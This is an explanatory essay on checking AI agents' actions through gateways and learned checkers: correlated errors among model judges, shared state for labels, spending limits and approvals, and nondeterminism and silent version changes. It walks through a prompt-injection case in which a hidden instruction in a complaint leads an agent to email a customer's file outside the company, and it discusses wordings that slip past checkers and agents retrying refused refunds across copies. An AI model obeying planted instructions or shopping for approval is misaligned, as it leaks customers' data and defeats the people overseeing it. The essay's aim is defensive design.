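Far more data exists on models that answer test questions, because public leaderboards keep hundreds of models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. The 71 models there agreed 60 percent of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per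 question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy also mattered, and on HELM it mattered more than company. Two models with accuracy well above average shared their wrong answers considerably more often there than two average models from the same company. A retailer that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore be buying two of the more similar models on the market.

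These percentages don't apply directly to a gateway. A checker can only allow or block, so two checkers that are both wrong about a refund always agree. The retailer needs to know how often both are wrong about the same refund. Kim and colleagues provide evidence that models often go wrong in the same way, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Mistakes still became more similar as models became more capable. The researchers then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after correcting for those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers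 and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model had got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model 41 percent.

Shared mistakes affect a single gateway as much as several. If the retailer's checker resembles Model A, it may accept the mistake that led Model A to propose the refund.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a larger panel could outvote such mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

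Kohli recorded for each judge which pairs it got wrong and correlated these records for every two judges. The average correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth, where φ is that average:

> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As k grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the panel to the equivalent of three independent votes. This figure describes how much information a vote contains, while Yang's figure for layers describes how often every checker misses at once.

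The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs by majority vote, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent votes would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two similar sets of questions, though a company would need the right answers to know which judge was best.

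Mixing suppliers didn't stop the judges from making the same mistakes. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the full panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share, which probably explains part of the result. But Kohli also had the judges choose the better of two answers in a test with fixed right answers, and on that test the nine judges together were worth 1.99 votes.

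*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of fifteen models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

### Shared training or shared difficulty?

Language models learn from much the same public text by similar methods, so they could easily pick up the same misconceptions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* lists shared data, designs, prompts and ways of failing as reasons why judges depend on one another. Checkers may also make the same mistakes because some cases are hard for everybody, which is the explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for ordinary programs. If training is the cause, a checker trained very differently should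 help. If difficulty is the cause, that checker would struggle with the same refunds, and the retailer would do better to spend the money on giving the checkers more information, such as the customer's order history.

Kohli's results seem to favour training over difficulty as the explanation for the panel's shortfall. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and could attribute only 6.8 percent of the shortfall to difficulty. With ten groups, the figure was 13.5 percent.

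Other studies attribute much more of the overlap in mistakes to difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) uses the results of 72 models on HELM to estimate how hard each question is. Accounting for this difficulty sharply reduces the apparent correlation between models and makes it slightly negative for some pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a language model and found no pair whose shared failures clearly exceeded the agreement between repeated tests of the same model without a safeguard. On their main model, the difficulty of each harmful request accounted for 71 percent of the association between safeguards, excluding one that blocked nearly everything. On a more cautious model, difficulty accounted for only 34 percent.

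Much of this disagreement comes from how each study measures difficulty. Kohli's measure comes from people, but a sentence that people find easy can still be hard for every language model, and the resulting errors are counted as unexplained shared error. Estimating difficulty from the models' own failures has the opposite fault. If every model has learned the same misconception from the same text, they all fail the question, and the effect of their shared training is counted as difficulty.

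Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other checkers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on which checkers did the scoring and how reviews were counted. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the exact share, and that the remainder doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Yang also tested whether disguised commands explained why two judges missed the same action. If anything, disguised commands got past both judges less often than plain ones did.

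A third possibility is that the models are right and the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this for small models that estimate quantities. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent. Mistakes in the key were therefore a minor cause here, and similar training text and the nature of the questions remain possible causes.

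To separate the two, an experiment could train otherwise identical models on different text and give them the same requests. Discussing their own results, Alotaibi and Ahmed make the related point that someone would have to change the model and keep the safeguards fixed to learn whether the safeguards fail together because they all surround the same model.

### Where a mixed panel still helps

In 2024 Pat Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli sees no contradiction, because Verga's team compared panels with the average judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. A company that doesn't know which judge is best for its own requests can gain from a panel, which evens out its members' quirks.

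Better ways of combining the judges' votes may help. *From Many Voices to One* describes a method that estimates how the judges' errors are related and accounts for influences that mislead several judges, such as the length of an answer. According to Kohli, this method cuts the combined verdict's error by up to 25 percent. The established methods Kohli tested closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli expects the newer method to meet the same limit but did not test it.

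The voting results are also less discouraging for gateways in series than they seem, because these gateways don't vote. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right. A gateway that blocks whenever any judge objects doesn't need to, though it raises more false alarms.

Disagreement between judges can help identify which cases need human review. Kohli's panel was right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1 percent when at least one dissented. The retailer could pay refunds automatically when its judges agree and send the rest to a clerk. That rule would have sent 681 of the 1,000 cases in Kohli's test to a person. Refunds are probably more clear-cut than the sentences in that test, and a panel of two or three would disagree less often than a panel of nine. The retailer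 would still have to count the disagreements on its own refunds to estimate how much work would be left for clerks.

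## What if a permission depends on earlier actions?

The retailer's support agent may read a customer's file, and it may email people outside the company. It usually shouldn't send such an email after reading a file, because the email could contain what it has just read. To enforce this, a gateway needs state, and when there are several gateways, each may hold only part of it. The three kinds of state that matter most here are labels that record where data came from, spending limits, and single-use approvals. Gateways can copy labels to one another fairly safely. Limits and approvals are harder to share, because two gateways with copies of the same limit or approval can both use it.

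### Two gateways, two correct approvals

In the partitioned layout described earlier, email and the customer database were behind the same gateway. Suppose the retailer instead uses a data gateway to control the database and a mail gateway to control outgoing email, each with its own records. A complaint then arrives with a hidden instruction to send the customer's details to an outside address.

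1. The agent asks the data gateway for the file of customer 4417. She has an open complaint, so the gateway approves the request and records the read.
2. The file enters Model A's context, which already contains the hidden instruction.
3. Model A writes an email that gives the customer's address and recent orders in ordinary prose.
4. The agent asks the mail gateway to send it. The gateway's rule forbids outside email from any session that has read a customer file. It searches its own records, finds no such read, and approves.

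Both gateways followed their rules, but the mail gateway wrongly treated a missing record of a read as meaning that no read had happened. Forge, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, uses the same convention because its rules are in Datalog, a database query language that treats a fact as false if it is neither recorded nor derivable from the records. This convention is reasonable for one gateway with complete records, but not for a gateway that handles half the traffic.

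The retailer could reverse the rule, so that the mail gateway refuses every outside email unless it can prove from its records that the email is harmless. Forge supports rules of this kind too. The gateway would refuse the leak, but also every legitimate outside email for which it had no proof. To stop the leak without refusing those legitimate emails, the retailer has to get the missing fact from one gateway to the other.

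### Labels that travel with the data

The data gateway can attach a label to the file, such as "customer 4417", and sign it so that the agent can't alter it unnoticed. The software around the model copies the label to anything made from the file. The mail gateway then checks the signature, compares the email's recipient with the label and refuses to send the email. It would allow a reply to customer 4417 at her own address. The gateway has to treat an email without a label as sensitive, or the agent could leak the file by dropping its label.

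Forge labels an event as carrying sensitive data if it reads a sensitive source or depends on an earlier event that carries sensitive data. The label therefore passes from the file to a summary, from the summary to a draft, and from the draft to the email. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and monitor with a similar rule, under which a combined result is as sensitive as its most sensitive input.

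When a language model writes an email, it is hard to tell which of its inputs influenced the text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model may misreport what it read, so the surrounding software has to record this instead. A cautious system assumes that everything in the model's context influenced everything it wrote afterwards. But then, once the agent has read one customer file, even an order for packing tape carries the label "customer 4417", and the mail gateway blocks it from going to the supplier.

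The retailer can avoid this by handling the packing tape in a separate session. It can also let a trusted program remove labels. In Agenra's main example, such a program copies the approved fields from a confidential report and labels the result public. The monitor doesn't check whether the program left the secrets out.

Labels can also disappear when the agent's software condenses a conversation or a store of notes that has grown too long. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of memory systems that merge old notes, in which a claim lost the restrictions on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Storing a label with each note eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. The opposite error can also occur, as one stranger's email may make a whole summary of many messages untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately.

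Finally, the label has to mean the same thing at both gateways. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that reads only "may send mail". The mail service can confirm that the credential is genuine but cannot stop the summary from going to Bob. Something similar could happen if the retailer bought its two gateways from different suppliers and one of them recognised only the labels "public" and "confidential".

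### One limit, two gateways

If two gateways hold different labels for the same session, they can simply combine the labels. Spending limits don't work this way, because a payment at one gateway reduces what the other should allow.

Suppose the agent may pay couriers up to $1,000 a day through either of two gateways in different data centres. Each gateway has a copy of the limit and reports its payments to the other once a minute. Like replicas that keep separate counts, the gateways can each approve $1,000 before the next report, and the retailer then pays $2,000. This can happen without an attacker if the agent works on two tasks at once.

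| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend | A valid $600 payment, with nothing spent yet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gateway has a copy of the $1,000 limit | $2,000 | Goes through | Overspending before the copies synchronise |
| Each gateway has its own $500 limit | $1,000 | Both gateways refuse it | Refused payments while money is left |
| Both gateways ask one shared counter | $1,000 | Goes through | A network round trip for each payment |

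The gateways can adjust their separate limits. If the first gateway needs $600, it can request $100 of the second's share, so the two only have to communicate for unusual payments. But some limits can't be divided. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item but delegates the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user gets two items.

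No division of the $1,000 between the gateways is right for every day, because the retailer has to choose it in the morning without knowing which requests will come. Shivakumar and colleagues show the same problem in a small proof about overlapping permissions. One permission covers a single use of A or B, and another covers a single use of A or C. When the agent uses A, the monitor has to count that use against one of them. If it picks the first, a later request for B fails, and if it picks the second, a later request for C fails. A monitor that could foresee the next request would always choose correctly.

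A shared counter avoids dividing the limit, but it adds some delay to each payment. It also has to check and subtract in one indivisible step. If both gateways read "$1,000 left" before either subtracts its payment, together they can overspend. The counter should therefore take a single instruction, such as "subtract $600 if at least $600 remains", and finish it before starting the next. Zhou and Zhang describe this as reserving part of the limit before the purchase. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, they would keep the amount reserved until the bank confirms what happened. A learned checker that tracks spending only in its own context has no such counter, and its memory is much harder to share.

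### When the gateways lose contact

Gateways can't consult a shared counter, or each other, if the network between them fails. The CAP theorem describes what is possible then. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version in 2002. The letters stand for three properties:

- Consistency means that every answer is the one a single, up-to-date copy of the data would give.
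- Availability means that every working machine eventually gives a proper answer to each request it receives, not an error.
- Partition tolerance means that the system keeps its guarantees when the network splits and messages between the two sides are lost.

According to the theorem, no system can guarantee all three. Networks sometimes split, so designers have to choose between consistency and availability while the split lasts.

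In the courier example, suppose the network splits with $1,000 left, and the first gateway approves a payment of $700. The second gateway then receives another request for $700. No message has reached it, so it can't tell whether the first gateway has approved anything. If the first gateway had approved nothing, the second should approve the request. But if it approves now, the payments total $1,400, more than the $1,000 left. If it waits for the connection to return, or refuses because it can't check, it isn't available in the theorem's sense. Better software doesn't help, because the information the second gateway needs hasn't arrived.

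If the gateways must keep deciding during a split, the retailer therefore has to accept some wrong decisions, but it can choose which kind. If each gateway has a full copy of the limit, the gateways can wrongly approve payments, and the total approved can reach the limit multiplied by the number of gateways. If each has a separate $500 limit, they can wrongly refuse payments, such as the valid $600 one. For payments to couriers, wrong refusals usually cost less than wrong approvals.

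The retailer can also keep three copies of the counter and require two to agree on each payment. If a split isolates one copy, gateways that can reach the other two continue to approve payments, and a gateway on the isolated side refuses them. This keeps the count consistent, and most splits would stop payments in only part of the business. A gateway that has lost contact with the others can still handle requests that need no shared state, such as looking up opening hours, or comparing a refund with its order if it can reach the order.

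### Permissions that are out of date

Copies of a permission list can lag behind, just as copies of a limit can. Google's Zanzibar system, described in 2019, checks permissions for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. It keeps copies of the permissions around the world so that most checks can use a nearby one.

The engineers wanted to avoid what they called the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the readers of a document, and Charlie then adds new text. A server that has the new text but the old list of readers will show Bob something written after Alice removed him. Using the old list to show Bob the old text does less harm, because he could already read it.

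Zanzibar deals with this by giving the application a token that encodes the current time when Charlie saves the new text. The application stores the token with the text and sends it back whenever somebody wants to read that text. Zanzibar then has to use permissions at least as recent as the token. For older content, it can use an older copy of the permissions.

The retailer could protect new customer files this way after withdrawing a contractor's access, though the contractor's agent might still read old files for a short time. Refunds would need a stricter check, since an agent with an outdated permission can release money immediately.

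Some designs for agents accept the lag. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (Fleming, De Saint Marc and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Cisco, proposes nodes that sit between agents and check their messages. The nodes spread policy changes by gossip, meaning that each passes updates to others until all have the same policy. Fleming and colleagues expect a rule learned in the eastern United States to reach Europe rapidly, and they leave synchronisation as an engineering matter. Until the update arrives, the European nodes apply the old policy.

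A permission can also be out of date because it is written into a token. Bearer tokens give access to whoever presents them, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that a gateway can verify them without contacting a central service. This keeps the gateway working during a network split, but a revocation may not reach it until the token expires. Suppose the retailer revokes the support agent's right to issue refunds while its token has ten minutes left. If the hourly count has just restarted, the agent can still issue twenty refunds of $100, for a total of $2,000. A one-minute token would shorten the exposure, but software can send twenty requests in a minute, so the retailer also needs the spending limit.

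Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a draft architecture that sets these requirements separately for each object. Each record of delegated authority has an expiry time and the longest delay the company will tolerate before a revocation takes effect. High-risk permissions should be short-lived, and the gateway should check them online. No delay is tolerated for budgets, so when an agent divides its budget among several others, the accounting has to happen in one indivisible step. At the retailer, a day-old permission might be good enough for opening hours and a minute-old one for customer files, while courier payments might need a live check. The proposal has no performance tests to support it, but matching the check to the permission seems more sensible than running the strictest check on every request.

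According to Zhou and Zhang, what even an immediate revocation can stop depends on how far an action has progressed. Revoking access to the customer database stops future reads, but the agent still has the files it has already read, and only labels or similar controls can limit their use. Stopping a payment request that has reached the bank requires the bank's cooperation, and a delivered email cannot be recalled.

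### One approval, several payments

A single-use approval works like a spending limit, but it limits the number of uses to one. Citing *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Shah and Kathrotia report that agents can use such an approval several times when they retry, change their plan or restart after a crash.

In their example, a person approves a transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. The first token has already been used, so the system issues a second one under the same approval, and another $500 goes out even though each token was used only once.

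Xu and colleagues tested how often agents propose an equivalent action again when the outcome of the first is uncertain. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in four ways, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 percent. The rate was 58 percent after a lost confirmation, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result and 24 percent after a delegation or restart.

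These rates cover only cases where something has already gone wrong, so they don't mean that agents repeat 40 percent of all payments. They count repeated proposals, and whether a proposal becomes a second payment depends on the system that issues the tokens. A simple system that tracked only used tokens issued a new one every time. In separate scripted tests, four published systems for controlling agents' actions did the same, including one designed around single-use grants.

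The remedy is for the issuer to keep a lasting record of the action, the person's confirmation and the number of uses left. If the agent asks again, the issuer returns the existing record instead of granting a new permission. Before the payment goes out, the issuer marks the use as taken in one indivisible step, so two gateways can't both take it. Revocations go through the same record, so a revocation stops the payment only if it is recorded before the use is marked as taken.

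Xu and colleagues built two versions of this remedy. One sends the agent's software a signed description of the permission, and the other keeps everything on the server. Both prevented every duplicate in the tests, so the protection comes from the shared record, not from a better token. The retailer's two gateways therefore have to consult the same record, whichever kind of token they accept.

The system also has to save the record to permanent storage before sending the request. *PACE* (2026) points out that if the record is only in memory, the system can lose it in a crash and then automatically repeat an action that nobody can undo.

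The payment company still has to recognise repeated requests by their number, as with the double refund after a gateway crash. Xu and colleagues used a tool that didn't do this, and duplicates occurred despite the record.

Agents make this harder than ordinary software does, because they may not repeat the request exactly. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool. For example, it might replace the $38 refund with refunds of $20 and $18. Xu and colleagues convert each call to a standard form before comparing it with the record, which reduced the share of equivalent calls that escaped detection from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. That test covered 27 high-risk tools, and each needed its own conversion rules.

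### Spending the permission before the tool runs

Agenra shows how a monitor can handle labels, limits and approvals together. Python software passes each call to a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can write proofs about their code and have the computer check them. The core checks the labels, the recipient, any required approval, and how many uses remain on two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's. The tool runs only after every check passes and the core has subtracted the use from both lists and marked the approval as used.

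If the tool fails, Agenra does not restore the permission that the call used. For the kettle refund, a timeout at the payment company would use up the clerk's approval, and she would have to check what happened and approve the refund again. This is inconvenient, but the payment may have gone through despite the timeout. Dyad, an open-source program for building apps, restores a user's quota when a message fails, which is sensible for free messages because a mistake does little harm.

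Shivakumar and colleagues prove that each approval releases at most one call, even if the tool fails, and that the call must match the approved operation and arguments exactly. The proof covers the monitor's logic, but it assumes that the Python software that translates the rules and runs the tools works correctly, that the declarations of what each tool does and the labels on the original sources are accurate, and that the approver's judgement is sound. It also assumes that every call goes through the monitor and that the monitor handles one call at a time, which a lock enforces.

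This proof doesn't cover two copies of Agenra with separate records, since each could accept its own copy of the same approval. A company with several gateways could put one Agenra core behind all of them, but that core would then be a shared point of failure.

Widening a permission can also block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits, and the permission for B comes before the one for A. If somebody widens the B permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A again but can no longer delete B.

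Agenra includes a checker that tests whether a change preserves existing tasks. Of 51 test changes, it certified all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke something, though Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the test set themselves. The checker doesn't establish that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every existing task but also permits a second email.

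### One task spread over several providers

The retailer can keep one record for all its gateways because it owns them. A model provider can link requests from one account and refuse a request that looks harmless alone but completes something harmful. But if a user divides the task among several providers, each receives only its own part, so none has a record of the whole task.

That provider can't see what the user asked elsewhere, what answers came back, whether another provider refused, or how the user combined the results. The user may have a different name on each account. Labels wouldn't help, because a person can copy the text of an answer without its label.

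Providers could share records, but they would have to show customers' prompts to competitors and find a way to match accounts. Sharing only the names of accounts they have already banned would reveal less, but it would miss anyone no provider has caught yet. A user can also run part of the task on an open-weight model, and then there may be no provider to keep a record.

A company's own model gateway can log more of a task than a single model provider can. If the retailer's agents can reach Model A and Model B only through that gateway, its log contains both halves of a task that neither provider could piece together.

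## Can a learned checker be verified and copied like ordinary software?

Nobody can verify a learned checker by reading it, and two copies of the same checker can give different verdicts on the same refund. The case for a single audited gateway depended on people being able to examine its code, and the case for replicas depended on every copy refusing what one copy refuses. Written rules meet both conditions. A company with a learned checker can regain much of this ability to inspect the gateway and keep its copies consistent by letting a small rule-based program make the final decision, but only for the parts of the decision that somebody can write down.

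### Reading a rule and testing a model

Suppose the retailer limits each refund to the order total minus any earlier refunds. The code that enforces this limit compares two numbers. An auditor who reads the code knows what it will do with every possible refund, including those requested in attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The wording of the customer's email can't affect the result, because the email isn't an input to the code.

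A learned checker has to read the email to judge whether a complaint is genuine. Its verdict comes from calculations with billions of numbers set during training, and an auditor can't identify which of them make it refuse a second refund for the same kettle. So the auditor has to test it. If the checker stops all of 1,000 improper refunds, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 0.3 percent of improper refunds like those in the sample. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in a million, the auditor would have to test about three million improper refunds without a miss.

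The miss rate in the auditor's random sample doesn't apply to an attacker who finds one wording that gets past the checker. The attacker can use that wording every time, so the miss rate for their refunds is close to 100 percent. The auditor also can't test every input. Khan's program could check every order of events in small configurations of a gate, but a 100-word complaint drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^400 possible forms.

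A proof would make testing unnecessary, but it needs an exact statement of what to prove. The retailer can state exactly that a refund must not exceed the order total. It uses a learned checker for complaints because it can't state exactly what makes a complaint dishonest. If it could, it could write a rule instead of using the model.

Text can also influence a learned checker in ways it can't influence a comparison of two numbers. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents in which a language model judges requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program. The model received the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation, but not the output of tools. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.12 percent of the time, compared with 7.06 percent for attacks that didn't. Most of the successful attacks involved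 actions that are not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file, so a plausible excuse seems to have helped mainly in doubtful cases.

### What an audit can still establish

An audit can estimate the checker's error rate on a named sample. If the checker misses 100 of 1,000 improper refunds, its miss rate on refunds of that kind is probably between 8 and 12 percent. An audit can also prove that a weakness exists by finding one example. Auditors can read the ordinary code around the model as they would any other program, to check what text the model receives, what happens if it doesn't answer, and whether an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.

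The error rate applies only to the setup the auditor tested. Yang ran what the records list as the same version of Claude Opus under two sets of conditions, and it missed 48 of 560 harmful actions under one set and 72 under the other. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of add-ons for AI agents, a model classified the add-ons, and rewording its instructions changed 18 of 200 verdicts. So if the retailer edits one sentence of its checker's instructions, it has to repeat the tests, but the proof about the order total still holds.

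### Why copies of ordinary software agree

Engineers have a standard argument for why copies of a program can stand in for one another. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, set it out in 1990, ten years before the paper on enforceable policies. A state machine in this sense is a program that keeps some stored values and processes requests one at a time. Each request may change the stored values, produce an output, or both. Copies of it give the same outputs if they meet three conditions:

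1. All copies start with the same stored values.
2. All copies process the same requests in the same order.
3. Each step is deterministic, so the same stored values and the same request always produce the same result.

The order matters whenever requests compete for something. Suppose the retailer has paid $1,950 of its $2,000 daily limit, and requests for $38 and $40 arrive together. Only one fits within the remaining $50, so each copy of the checker approves the request it handles first and refuses the other. Copies that use the same order reach the same verdicts and have the same amount left.

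The number of copies needed depends on how they fail. If a faulty copy stops, t + 1 copies can survive t failures, because any copy still running gives the right answer. If a faulty copy can give wrong answers, Schneider requires 2t + 1 copies and uses the majority's output. The retailer needs three copies to survive one such fault.

All of this depends on the third condition. Schneider requires outputs to depend only on the sequence of requests, "independent of time and any other activity in a system". A language model running on a shared server usually doesn't meet that requirement.

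### How other customers' requests can change a verdict

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the answer should not vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of work by the company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

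Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. This rounding would not make results vary if the computer always added in the same order. But a server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a change in the batch's size can change how the software divides up its sums, and so the order of the additions. The retailer's refund check can therefore give a different result because of other customers' requests in the same batch.

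These differences are tiny and matter only when two verdicts are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Each extra token is another chance to diverge, so models that reason at length before answering are more exposed than those that give short answers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent with the number and type of processors and the batch size, even though it always picked the most probable token.

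How often does a verdict change? Studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

| What the researchers repeated | Share of results that changed |
|---|---|
| Refusal tests on three small models, with only the batching changed | About 0.16% after a person reviewed the changes |
| Safety checks by general language models, with nothing changed | 4.0 to 8.6% |
| Classification of 200 agent add-ons at temperature zero, with nothing changed | 5.5% |
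| Choosing the better of two answers, with nothing changed | 21.2% |

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the lowest figure. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes between refusing and complying, but only 17 were real. Most of the others were the same refusal in different words. In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent, and more changes were towards refusal than away from it.

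*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports the range of 4.0 to 8.6 percent for language models used as judges. Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to classify unsafe text, never changed its verdict in the one set of cases for which the study gives a figure. The 5.5 percent figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The highest figure, from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), is a poor guide to gateways because the two models compared were almost equally good, so many of the choices were close.

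Batching alone therefore looks like a small part of the variation that customers see, although these studies used different models and tasks. Special software can remove that part by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but a checker made repeatable this way also repeats its mistakes. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had seemed to change, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with the special version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy for another widely used serving program. The retailer can choose such software if it runs the checker on its own machines, but a customer of an outside provider generally has to accept whatever the provider runs.

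### Replicas that become alternatives

If copies can disagree, an agent can improve its chances by sending a refused refund to another copy. Suppose a borderline refund has an 8 percent chance of approval at each attempt, and the verdicts vary independently. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one copy has approved it is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent. Most improper refunds are less likely to be approved than this one, but an attacker can look for wording that raises the chance.

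Majority voting also works less well with learned checkers. If one of three rule-based copies disagrees with the other two, the retailer knows that copy is faulty, whereas a learned copy may disagree because its machine is faulty or because the refund is borderline. Agreement among all three learned copies is weak evidence that the verdict is right, since copies of one model share mistakes even more than different models do.

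### When the checker is not the one the auditor tested

A provider can also change a model, or the machines it runs on, without changing its name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September of that year. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and intends the quality to be the same on all three.

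From 5 August, the first fault sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. A second fault occasionally made the model produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in a method for quickly finding the most probable token, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could make this fault appear or disappear.

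Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The report covers answers in general and gives no count of changed safety verdicts. But it shows that a provider can serve a degraded model for weeks without its tests detecting the problem. A gateway's failover would not help either because, as techtrenches.dev points out, failover reacts to errors, and a worse answer is returned as a success.

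The retailer can regularly send its live checker a fixed set of refunds with known answers. This catches faults that affect many requests more easily than faults that affect few. If 16 percent of requests go to bad servers, a set of 50 sent in separate sessions will almost certainly reach one. At 0.8 percent, the chance is only 33 percent. A test that reaches a bad server can still miss the fault, because the server may give the right verdict on that refund.

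When Yang collected verdicts from Claude Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead in 50 of 112 batches of actions. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal, but 36 were visible only in a field in each response that named the version. Opus 4.8 judged 79 percent of the harmful actions in the collection on cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, compared with 32 percent in another collection. Yang doesn't claim to know why. An audit of Opus 5 would therefore have applied to just over half of the batches and would have been least relevant to the cloud actions.

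Some model names don't identify a version. Yang sent 1,638 requests to "deepseek-chat", and every response gave the model's name as "deepseek-v4-flash". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an existing name without notice, and that OpenAI returns a fingerprint of its system to help customers track such changes. The retailer's gateway should compare the returned name and any fingerprint with those of the version it tested, and hold the refund if they differ. This check relies on the provider reporting the version correctly. It would probably not have caught Anthropic's misrouted requests, which still went to Sonnet 4.

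### What a learned checker carries forward

A learned checker can keep much more information between requests than a spending counter, which keeps one number that anyone can look at. Some of the checker's information is harder to inspect.

The most immediate influence on a learned checker's verdict is whatever else is in its prompt. To save money, the retailer might ask its checker to judge ten refunds at once. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested how batching affects judgements of harm by Qwen3 models. Putting several items in one prompt changed 12.0 percent of a medium-sized model's decisions and 17.0 percent of a larger one's, while a trivial change to the prompt changed only 2.1 percent. Yang had judges rejudge 100 actions one at a time, and 10 to 16 percent of their verdicts differed from those they had given in batches of ten. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs,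 but the verdict on the kettle can evidently depend on the other nine refunds in the prompt.

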